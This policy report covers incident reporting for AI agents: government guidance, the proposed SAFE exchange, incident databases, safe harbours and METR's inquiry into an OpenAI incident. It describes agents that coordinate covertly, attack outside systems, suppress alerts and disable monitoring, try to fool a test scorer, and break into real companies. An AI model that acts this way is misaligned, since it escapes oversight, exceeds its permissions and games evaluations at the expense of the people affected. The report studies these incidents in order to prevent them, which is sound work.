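Preparation covers two practices, the first of which is technical. The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, to run it on computers set up for a single use, and to block every internet address except those on an approved list. Developers should also restrict the channels agents can use to talk to one another, and any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or keep itself running. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a channel nobody had meant them to have. Anthropic's tests were accidentally connected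 to the internet, but an approved list, if set up correctly, would still have blocked access to the outside companies' systems. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit such mistakes.

Second, developers should decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, rehearse their response, bring in outside auditors, and open a channel through which other organisations can report that an agent has affected them. Such a channel is much more useful if agents carry identifiers. Hugging Face could not have used a reporting channel in July because it didn't know whose agents were attacking it.

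At the detection stage, developers should monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors themselves. An agent able to take over a computer might be able to disable the software monitoring it. Developers can test a monitor by staging a forbidden action and seeing whether an alarm reaches someone who can act on it. Such a drill might have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff would advise against stopping a flagged run.

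In the response stage, collecting evidence can conflict with shutting down the activity. If a developer stops an agent by deleting the single-use computer it ran on, the only record of what the agent did may be lost too. The logs therefore have to be stored elsewhere before anyone needs them.

Recovery means verifying and strengthening containment before any agent resumes work. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July, agents reached the internet again within a day.

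The last stage, reporting, has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Separating them is sensible because each group needs different information at a different time. Services Australia needed to know quickly which system had a weakness, while other developers needed a longer technical account that could wait. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer can follow the first seven and skip the three on reporting to avoid embarrassment.

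The guidance is also a poor fit for agents in ordinary use. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies add that it may also apply to deployers. An accounts office could use some of it, such as the advice to limit the agent's access to the bank and choose in advance who can switch it off. Other parts are designed for tests that end. The office can't wipe the agent's computer after each task, because the agent needs the same mailbox every day and has to remember the printer's account number from July. The office also can't use the advice on protecting a model's weights, because it doesn't have them.

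NSA (2026) nevertheless encouraged every organisation that uses super intelligence to adopt the practices. Its press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent", whereas under the guidance an action can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker directed, so the office deletion prompted by a hidden email would be a control incident only under the press release's description. A firm that read only the press release would therefore keep different records of the same kind of event from a firm that read only the guidance.

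NIST has started work on the wider problem. Its report IR 8621, announced on 2 November, sets out the findings of a May workshop where more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities discussed gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to incidents. NIST's planned work includes updating SP 800-61, its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clarifying responsibilities would matter most for the misdirected £840, since none of these parties has a duty to start an investigation.

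Slides from the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, describe two lines of work. One adapts existing cybersecurity practice to attacks on AI systems. The other deals with misuse and malfunction, concentrating on harm to national security and public safety. An agent that pays the wrong suppliers without anyone noticing is malfunctioning, but it causes neither kind of harm, so the work may not cover such cases until a later round.

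### SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange

Another set of workshop slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which people often confuse. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. The Super Intelligence Force wants incident reporting, while the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is mainly an attempt at information sharing.

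The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It published its draft SAFE guidelines for comment on 4 August, by which time it had grown from about two dozen members to more than 120, including Visa, Capital One and Intel. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face as the lead drafters.

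According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report three kinds of event: an AI system accessing or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation, an AI system breaching confidential information, and an agent continuing to probe a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials.

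The third category is unusual because it concerns the operator's conduct as well as the agent's. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Under a rule like this, that decision could itself make an event reportable.

"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft. A company may explain that its agent believed it was in a simulation, but must still file the report. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation when they broke into real companies, and Google stressed that Gemini stopped once it recognised its targets as real. Under SAFE, both facts would belong in the report, but neither would excuse the company from filing it. The rule also saves time, because investigators can often establish within a day that an agent entered a system without permission, but may need weeks to work out why.

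A member would first notify the affected organisations as soon as possible. It would then send SAFE a confidential initial report within four working days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days "when appropriate", and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, and says that security, legal or investigative constraints could hold back the 30-day account.

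Suppose OpenAI, which is not a member, had been bound by these deadlines during the Medicare breach, and that they ran from 12 August, by which time its security team had documented the breach. The exchange would have received a confidential report by 18 August, and the public a first account by 11 September. Australians instead heard about the breach from their government on 24 September. But the warning to Services Australia might have come no earlier, because the 72-hour limit protects customers, and Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer. Only the "as soon as possible" limit would have applied, and OpenAI's reason for waiting was that it wanted to finish its investigation first. A fixed deadline for warning every affected party would close this gap.

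SAFE would also miss many of the failures that agents cause in offices, because its drafters, mostly security and infrastructure companies, designed it for security incidents. An agent that deletes its own firm's customer list has not touched a third party's system or leaked anything. An agent that pays a forged invoice has not gained unauthorised access either. Even the false murder tip might not qualify, since Anthropic's model sent it through a form that anyone may use.

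Within that field, the exchange could find control failures that recur across companies, which no single company could do from its own incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a process in which analysts look for such failures among members, then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that others can reuse. Suppose three members in different industries each find that a hidden line in a PDF made their agent send files to a stranger. Each might treat it as a one-off. Analysts who saw all three reports could identify the common trick and publish a rule for detecting it, even if the developer of the underlying model took no part.

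The usual method for sharing security flaws doesn't work well when a model uses access it should not have reached. In such cases there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to number, says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

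The drafters took their model from aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for flight safety. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared an agent's scaffolding to a flight recorder because it monitors everything the agent does. The comparison with aviation is weaker on legal protection. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but SAFE has no safe harbour to protect companies that disclose their own failures. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers", and a private alliance cannot promise what those agencies, or a court, would do with what they learned.

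Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", as one would expect from companies that had chosen to join. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. Since most prominent agents run on those three companies' models, the exchange would lack reports from the organisations with the most logs. The three have their own channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, but the banks and hospitals that deploy their models don't belong to it. SAFE would at least be open to deployers, cloud companies and independent researchers.

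SAFE does not appear to be running yet, and its deadlines will not bind anyone until it accepts its first report. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as a current request for comments rather than a working service. On 14 September, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had joined the foundation, which gives the project an established host and a neutral place to settle its rules.

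### Databases built from published accounts

The public databases have been running for years and do not depend on companies' cooperation. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published account of a failure. An editor checks that the event fits the database's definition of an incident, then adds the link to the existing entry for that event or, if there is none, opens a new one. The entry names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed.

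The word "alleged" matters because editors rely on published accounts and can't inspect the systems involved. One entry concerns a cryptocurrency trading agent that allegedly transferred 55.5 ether out of a wallet after someone fed it fraudulent prompts through its dashboard. The case came to light easily because cryptocurrency transfers are recorded on a public ledger and people were already following the agent online. But if an accounts agent sent £840 to a forger, only the firm and the bank would have records of it.

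AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, and it covers a wider range, including disputes over systems that people object to but that have not failed. The OECD's monitor depends less on volunteers. Its software scans news articles, picks out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, and groups articles about the same event. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than editors could read, but it also explains how a study of nearly 700 cases could become a single entry.

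All three can record a failure only if someone notices it, connects it with an agent and makes it public. For the OECD, and usually for the other two, a journalist must then write about it. Suppose, as an invented example, that people notice half of all failures and describe one in ten of those publicly, that one in a hundred of the public descriptions leads to a news article, and that half of the articles reach a database. Then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 4,000, of all failures would be recorded. An agent with 9,000 failures a year, the figure calculated earlier for Muse, would appear about twice a year.

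Those two cases would not be typical, because journalists choose stories that are dramatic, easy to explain or connected with a famous company. They are more likely to report a deleted photo collection than a wrong supplier code. Failures inside businesses are the least likely to appear, since the staff who notice them may not have permission to discuss them, and the firm gains nothing from telling its customers. A researcher who used the databases to decide which agents were safest might recommend those whose owners had kept failures from becoming public.

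The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure exist, and they are open to people whom every other scheme leaves out. A victim can publish an account and submit the link without belonging to an alliance or waiting for a company to admit the failure. The printer that never received its £840 could do this today, but it would first have to find out that an agent was involved.

Databases could collect more information about private failures by taking confidential reports directly, as SAFE proposes. They would then need staff to verify the reports and protect the people who sent them. A volunteer project that collects links to news stories has avoided that expense so far because journalists have already done some of the checking.

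### Guidance in other countries

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known public body that studies agents closely without regulating them. Developers give it access to their models by agreement, and it publishes some of its findings. It cannot order a company to report an incident or withdraw an agent. Its strength is technical knowledge, and it also gets partial information about agents in use by funding the Loss of Control Observatory. When agents in its own tests targeted real people and organisations, it published the case. This set a useful precedent, although nobody outside the institute was responsible for checking its account.

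Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework recommends that they limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls, and tell users their responsibilities. It is voluntary, and an accounts office that applied all of it would still have no scheme for telling other firms what went wrong.

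Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes in its non-binding guidance on incident response that incidents are inevitable. It recommends judging a system by whether people can see what it is doing and whether they can contain it. If they can do neither, an organisation may not know how far an incident has spread and may shut down much more than it needs to. For example, a hospital that could not tell which of its agents had changed prescriptions might have to suspend them all, including the ones that only book appointments.

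The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose field overlaps with SAFE's, has also published an incident response framework. It helps a company's security team handle attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions or tampering with an agent's memory. Like the Singaporean and Japanese documents, it is written for the organisation that has the problem, and no central office collects the results.

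### Help for the people on the receiving end

Nearly all of this guidance is for organisations that build, test or use agents. It mentions people harmed by someone else's agent mainly as parties to notify. It gives them little advice on how to recognise an agent's activity in their own records, what evidence to keep, how to find out who runs the agent, or what help to ask for.

One reason to put developers first is that a few companies hold most of the logs and can fix a fault for everyone at once, while the possible victims include anyone with a website or a bank account. Yet victims were central to the cases of 2026. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and in the UK institute's case a volunteer maintainer rejected the malicious code. Neither had written guidance for the situation, though Hugging Face at least had a security team, unlike the volunteers who maintain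 a charting library or a small German wiki.

Some of the American measures partly address this. The ten practices include a channel for reports from affected third parties, and the Super Intelligence Force expects companies to offer remediation to the people they harm. But victims still need to know which company to approach, which is hard to find out if the agent has no identifier.

A shared contact point would let victims report an attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. Many countries already have computer emergency response teams, which take reports of ordinary cyberattacks from victims who don't know the attacker and pass them to whoever can act. A team could do the same for agents by sending a victim's records to the main developers and asking each to search its logs for a match. In July, such a request could have reached OpenAI as soon as Hugging Face noticed the attack.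 The search would find nothing if the agent ran on a downloaded model. The contact point should also have enough staff to read reports promptly, since OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours before anybody read it.

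## Why companies hold back incident reports

A well-staffed contact point can act only on failures that someone reports, and the people who know most about a failure often have the most to lose by describing it. If a firm reports that its agent paid a forged invoice, it spends staff time on the report and risks a lawsuit, a fine or bad press. Other firms can then use the report to guard against the same forgery without having helped to produce it. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Everyone can use it at once, including those who did nothing to produce it, so people tend to produce too little of it.

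### An example with ten firms

In this invented example, ten firms run similar agents, and each has one failure it could report. Each report gives every firm a benefit of 1, including the firm that files it, but that firm also loses 3 by filing. The table shows one firm's result.

| | This firm reports | This firm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine report | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 |
| The other nine stay silent | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

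Each of the ten firms gets a payoff 2 higher if it stays silent, whatever the others do. So nobody reports and every firm gets 0, although each would get 7 if they all reported. This can happen even if all ten care about safety.

One remedy is to lower the cost of reporting. If legal protection cuts it to 0.5, a firm gains 0.5 from its own report, so all ten report and each gets 9.5. A smaller cut might achieve nothing, because a firm would still lose 0.5 by reporting if protection only halved the cost to 1.5.

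The other remedy is to penalise silence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an authority discovers a concealed failure and fines the firm. The expected fine must exceed the 2 that the firm saves by staying silent, so the fine must exceed 10. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine must exceed 40. In general, if a report costs the firm *c* and brings it *b*, and the chance of discovery is *q*, the fine must exceed (*c* − *b*)/*q*. The remedies can also be combined. With the cost at 1.5 and the chance of discovery at 20%, any fine above 2.5 is enough.

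Actual penalties look small by this measure. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of its reporting law. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected fine for concealing one incident is at most $200,000, and a lawsuit or a lost contract could easily cost a large developer more than that. Many rules have no stated penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting serious incidents and a consequence for missing it, two of them from the EU.

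### What the example leaves out

A company that reports an incident already knows what went wrong, so its own gain of 1 has to come from something it gets in return, such as advice on a fix. If it gets nothing, it loses money even on a protected report, which costs 0.5. A reporting system therefore has to be useful to the companies that report as well as safe for them.

The ten firms also make their decision only once. Firms that deal with one another repeatedly could each agree to share reports for as long as the others do. A firm that broke the agreement would get 9 instead of 7 in that round, but nothing afterwards if the others stopped sharing. If it expected even one more round, it would do better to keep the agreement, since two rounds of sharing are worth 14. But the agreement works only if the others can tell when a firm has withheld a report, and a firm that hides its failures looks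 the same from outside as one that has none.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement by several large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is limited to national security and public safety, and it is unclear how much the companies use it.

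Sometimes a company expects the other party to reveal the failure anyway. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October were being tested by Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, which had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day, although no law required them to. Trajectory even disclosed a gap in its oversight that occurred while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each organisation was more open because it was certain the other would publish. In the ten-firm example, if discovery is certain, any penalty above 2 makes reporting worthwhile, and customers' loss of trust could be a large enough penalty. Neely accepts that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

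Victims can report only the incidents they notice. Criminologists call the crimes missing from official records the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to misbehaviour by AI agents. Data collected by Transluce moved the date of the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Companies' own disclosures had not gone back that far.

A reputation for candour may also help a developer sell to banks and hospitals, but only if those customers assume that developers that report no failures still have them. Otherwise, a developer that publishes twenty failures looks worse than one that publishes none.

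### Aviation's two million reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the best-known evidence that protection encourages reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others sent it more than 2 million reports between 1975 and 2023, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to two guarantees: NASA removes details that would identify the reporter, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, generally cannot use the report to punish anyone. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so reporters have less reason to fear it. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system.

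US regulations exclude accidents and criminal offences from the programme, and a pilot who deliberately broke a rule can still face a penalty. The protection covers only FAA penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue. On similar terms, a developer could safely report an agent that tried and failed to leave its sandbox, but the attack on Hugging Face would probably be excluded as the equivalent of an accident.

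ASRS mainly protects individuals who worry about losing their licences and jobs, whereas most proposed safe harbours for AI would mainly protect companies. An engineer who wanted to report a failure that the company preferred to hide would need separate protection.

A similar system for railways has been much less successful. The Federal Railroad Administration also had NASA run its confidential reporting system, but only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. ASRS, the aviation system, regularly gives the industry feedback on hazards, which gives people a reason to keep contributing. Protection makes reporting less risky, but the railway companies that left evidently saw too little benefit in it.

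### Cybersecurity's turn to compulsory reporting

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, if they followed its rules. This protection was much less useful to a company that wanted to explain how its own mistakes had let the attacker in.

Threat sharing grew but remained difficult. Dixon and Frase (2024) write in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that organisations struggled to find reliable and comprehensive information, and were unsure what they could share, how to share it, and whether they were complying with the law. In 2022, Congress told the cybersecurity agency CISA to write mandatory reporting rules for critical infrastructure. Under that law, operators must report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Bank regulators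 set a separate 36-hour deadline.

This history suggests protection made one kind of sharing easier but did not produce the incident record the government wanted. The history cannot show how much companies would have shared without protection.

Compulsory reporting can also change how companies behave before anything goes wrong. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. But the mandates accumulated with little coordination. By 2023, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, and some duplicated others, so a company could have to repeat the work of reporting for a single break-in.

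### Why agents are a harder case

Removing names from incident reports protects pilots because there are many thousands of them, but it would do little for frontier developers because there are only a handful. If a report described a new failure in a consumer agent with a million users, people in the industry could probably guess who made it. Large developers also compete closely. Wei and Heim note that these companies have been reluctant to share technical details about their models and training data, some of which could be critical for learning from incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about exposing intellectual property has contributed to under-reporting.

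The accounts office is one of thousands of similar firms, so nobody would recognise it in an anonymous report. But it might have only one failure worth reporting every few years, and an hour of a lawyer's time to check the rules could cost a good part of the £840 it lost. Fines are a poor tool for small deployers like this because nobody is likely to find out if they stay silent. A short form that needs no legal advice would probably do more to get them to report.

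Pesticide reporting shows how to collect information from scattered sources. In the United States, farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres all report to a network of agencies. Banks and software suppliers could report AI agent incidents much as poison control centres report pesticide poisonings, since they already hear from thousands of small firms when a payment goes wrong.

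Agents also change quickly, which reduces the value of an old report. If each report in the ten-firm example were worth only 0.3 to each firm, its total value would be 3, the same as its cost. If it were worth any less, reporting would leave the firms worse off even if they all did it. A lesson about a model that its developer has replaced could easily be worth that little, though a lesson about bank permissions might last for years. Quick, cheap reports therefore suit agents better than thorough ones that arrive after six months.

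Cooperation between developers also carries legal risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit accusing leading AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in development. Exchanging incident reports is very different from such an agreement, but a cautious company may want written assurance before sharing anything with a competitor. Wei and Heim advise policymakers to consider how antitrust law applies to safety information.

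### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its failures than most companies, and California is using some of that material in a lawsuit against it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers could use these findings to protect their own monitors, but *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cites both as evidence that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

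California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the competition law. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, and $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users. A company deciding whether to publish an incident report has to allow for that uncertainty.

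But California also blames OpenAI for disclosing too little. The state's Attorney General objects to the incidents missing from the company's public reports and to its answers to subpoenas, which allegedly consisted of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also said that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

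A lawyer at another developer could take the state's suit as a reason to publish less, because the state can quote whatever a company admits, or as a reason to publish a complete list, because the state treats omissions as deception. It is too early to know which conclusion companies will draw. In the ten-firm example, the suit makes reporting riskier and also raises the penalty for silence.

Other plaintiffs are also using companies' admissions. In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false murder tip, which Anthropic had itself reported to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes Anthropic's warning, in the filing for its planned share offering, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover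 a catastrophic AI incident. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their main risks, so plaintiffs can use compulsory disclosures as well as voluntary ones. A reporting duty would not remove the legal risk of disclosure, but it would make silence riskier for competitors that now avoid lawsuits by publishing nothing.

### The dispute over safe harbours

A safe harbour is legal protection for a company that reports its own failure promptly and in good faith. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage candid, early reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses.

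Some evidence suggests that legal risk discourages people from reporting incidents. Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the most common reasons for not reporting. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, although people do not always act as they say they would. Some firms also deliberately keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. A company that deploys an AI agent might, for example, delete the activity log that an investigator would need.

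The objection to a safe harbour is that it may protect companies at their victims' expense. If an agent's builder reports that it had known for three months that the agent accepted new bank details without checking them, other builders could act on that information at once. The same admission would be the best evidence for a firm that lost money to a forger and wants compensation. As Hoefer points out, a report of what engineers knew is valuable both to people preventing the next incident and to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

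Supporters of legal protection for incident reports argue that companies would never write the reports without it, so victims lose nothing. This is true of failures that would otherwise have stayed secret. But a company could wait until a failure was about to become public and then report it to gain protection. Courts have already let manufacturers hide product defects through confidential settlements and broad protective orders, so critics have reason to worry about another form of secrecy.

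Whether legal protection for incident reports is justified depends largely on what it covers. The law could keep the report itself out of court but let victims obtain the logs and internal messages behind it. The builder would still have to answer for its conduct, although the victim would have to find the evidence. Alternatively, the law could reduce fines for companies that report, without reducing victims' compensation. Broad immunity for the failure itself would be much harder to justify.

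The case for protection is strongest for near misses, which usually leave nobody to compensate. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the research that organisations should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. Where someone has suffered harm, a safe harbour could require the company to warn the victim before it receives protection. Under that rule, OpenAI would have risked losing protection because it took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

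Governments can also make concealment riskier by protecting employees who reveal it. If this raised the chance of discovery in the ten-firm example from 20% to 50%, the necessary fine would fall from 10 to 4. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting as separate gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

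### Combining several kinds of report

Making a report compulsory is a separate choice from making it confidential. A law can require a company to report to a regulator that keeps the details secret, and someone reporting voluntarily can publish the report. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Why people would report | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Penalty for silence | Serious harm | Companies may read the definition narrowly |
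| Voluntary and public | Reputation, or a wish to help others | Lessons a company is willing to share | Public reports can become evidence in lawsuits |
| Voluntary and confidential | Protection and useful feedback | Near misses | Victims and the public may learn nothing |
| Reports from the public | Need for help or redress | Failures the company missed or hid | Little technical detail |
| Mixed | Depends on the channel | A wide range of failures | Higher cost and duplicate reports |

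Hospital data show how much a mandate can increase reporting. Between 1998 and 2003, New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over a similar period, a voluntary national system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from New York. Dixon and Frase take this as evidence that voluntary reporting misses many events. But the gap may be partly due to the voluntary system's narrower definition, which covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm.

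The same state used its reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. That drop could be chance, so it is weaker evidence that the reports made patients safer.

Dixon and Frase propose a mixed system for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Professionals could voluntarily report incidents outside the legal definition, and members of the public could report harm they had experienced. A central authority would set the minimum information required in every report, and each agency could add questions for its own field. Dixon and Frase also want an independent board to investigate significant incidents.

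Wei and Heim are more doubtful that one system can serve both learning and accountability. They find that few systems manage both, because each goal requires different rules. Engineers will not volunteer mistakes if they expect to be fined, but a regulator cannot hold anyone to account if it promises never to impose fines. A regulator may also be reluctant to ask for reports that would make its own work look bad. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems where policymakers want both goals. Aviation has several, some run by regulators and others not.

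The two proposals are compatible if the channels are separate but use the same basic form. European aviation law already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and follows a principle called "just culture", which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Just culture would be harder to apply to a company than to a pilot, because someone would have to decide whether releasing an agent with a known fault was an honest mistake.

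A mixed system for agents could send reports of serious harm to a regulator and reports of near misses to a body with no power to punish. Companies would then have a reason to describe harm as a near miss. If an agent deleted 4,000 customer records and a technician restored them, the agent's builder might file a confidential report and never tell the firm using the agent that the fault was in the agent. The body receiving near-miss reports could prevent this by asking who was affected and refusing protection until the builder had told them.

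## Independent investigation and follow-up

A report that reaches the right body prevents further incidents only if someone finds the cause, warns others who run similar agents, and checks that the repair works. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal store from which they downloaded software. OpenAI dealt with the weakness that had let them in and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July. But agents had also been leaving one another messages in the store's cache, and the fresh copy still allowed this. By 8 July, new agents were exchanging messages there, and three days later hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

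### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked for that inquiry and agreed its terms with METR on 29 July. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR published its findings on 26 August.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems, so they asked OpenAI for records. It first gave them about 285 transcripts (the activity logs of individual agents), selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to an agent in their set. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could find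 the authors of only three of those.

OpenAI repeated the test with more messages, estimated that the set of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and collected a fuller set. In the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. Other investigators could use this check, since a company may unintentionally leave out important records.

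Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them all for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. They then checked samples by hand. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted harmful code under an innocent description.

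GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this conflict of interest, though OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

### What the agents were after

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the main message board they had worked out how to calculate the flags.

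The agents had calculated flags but did not simply submit them, because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. They therefore tried to fool the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

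If the agents had only been trying to get answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough to fix the problem. METR's account suggests also removing the impossible tasks and the shared cache.

METR also found substantial coordination. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task.

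### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, ExploitGym's role.

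The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for that kind of inquiry in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company separately hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. However, a company's paid advisers are not a substitute for an outside review of its repairs.

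OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it worried the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

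On LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* refused to call the inquiry independent because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. Both points are fair. METR published the limits of its inquiry, which lets readers judge the findings, but it could not answer the questions that OpenAI excluded.

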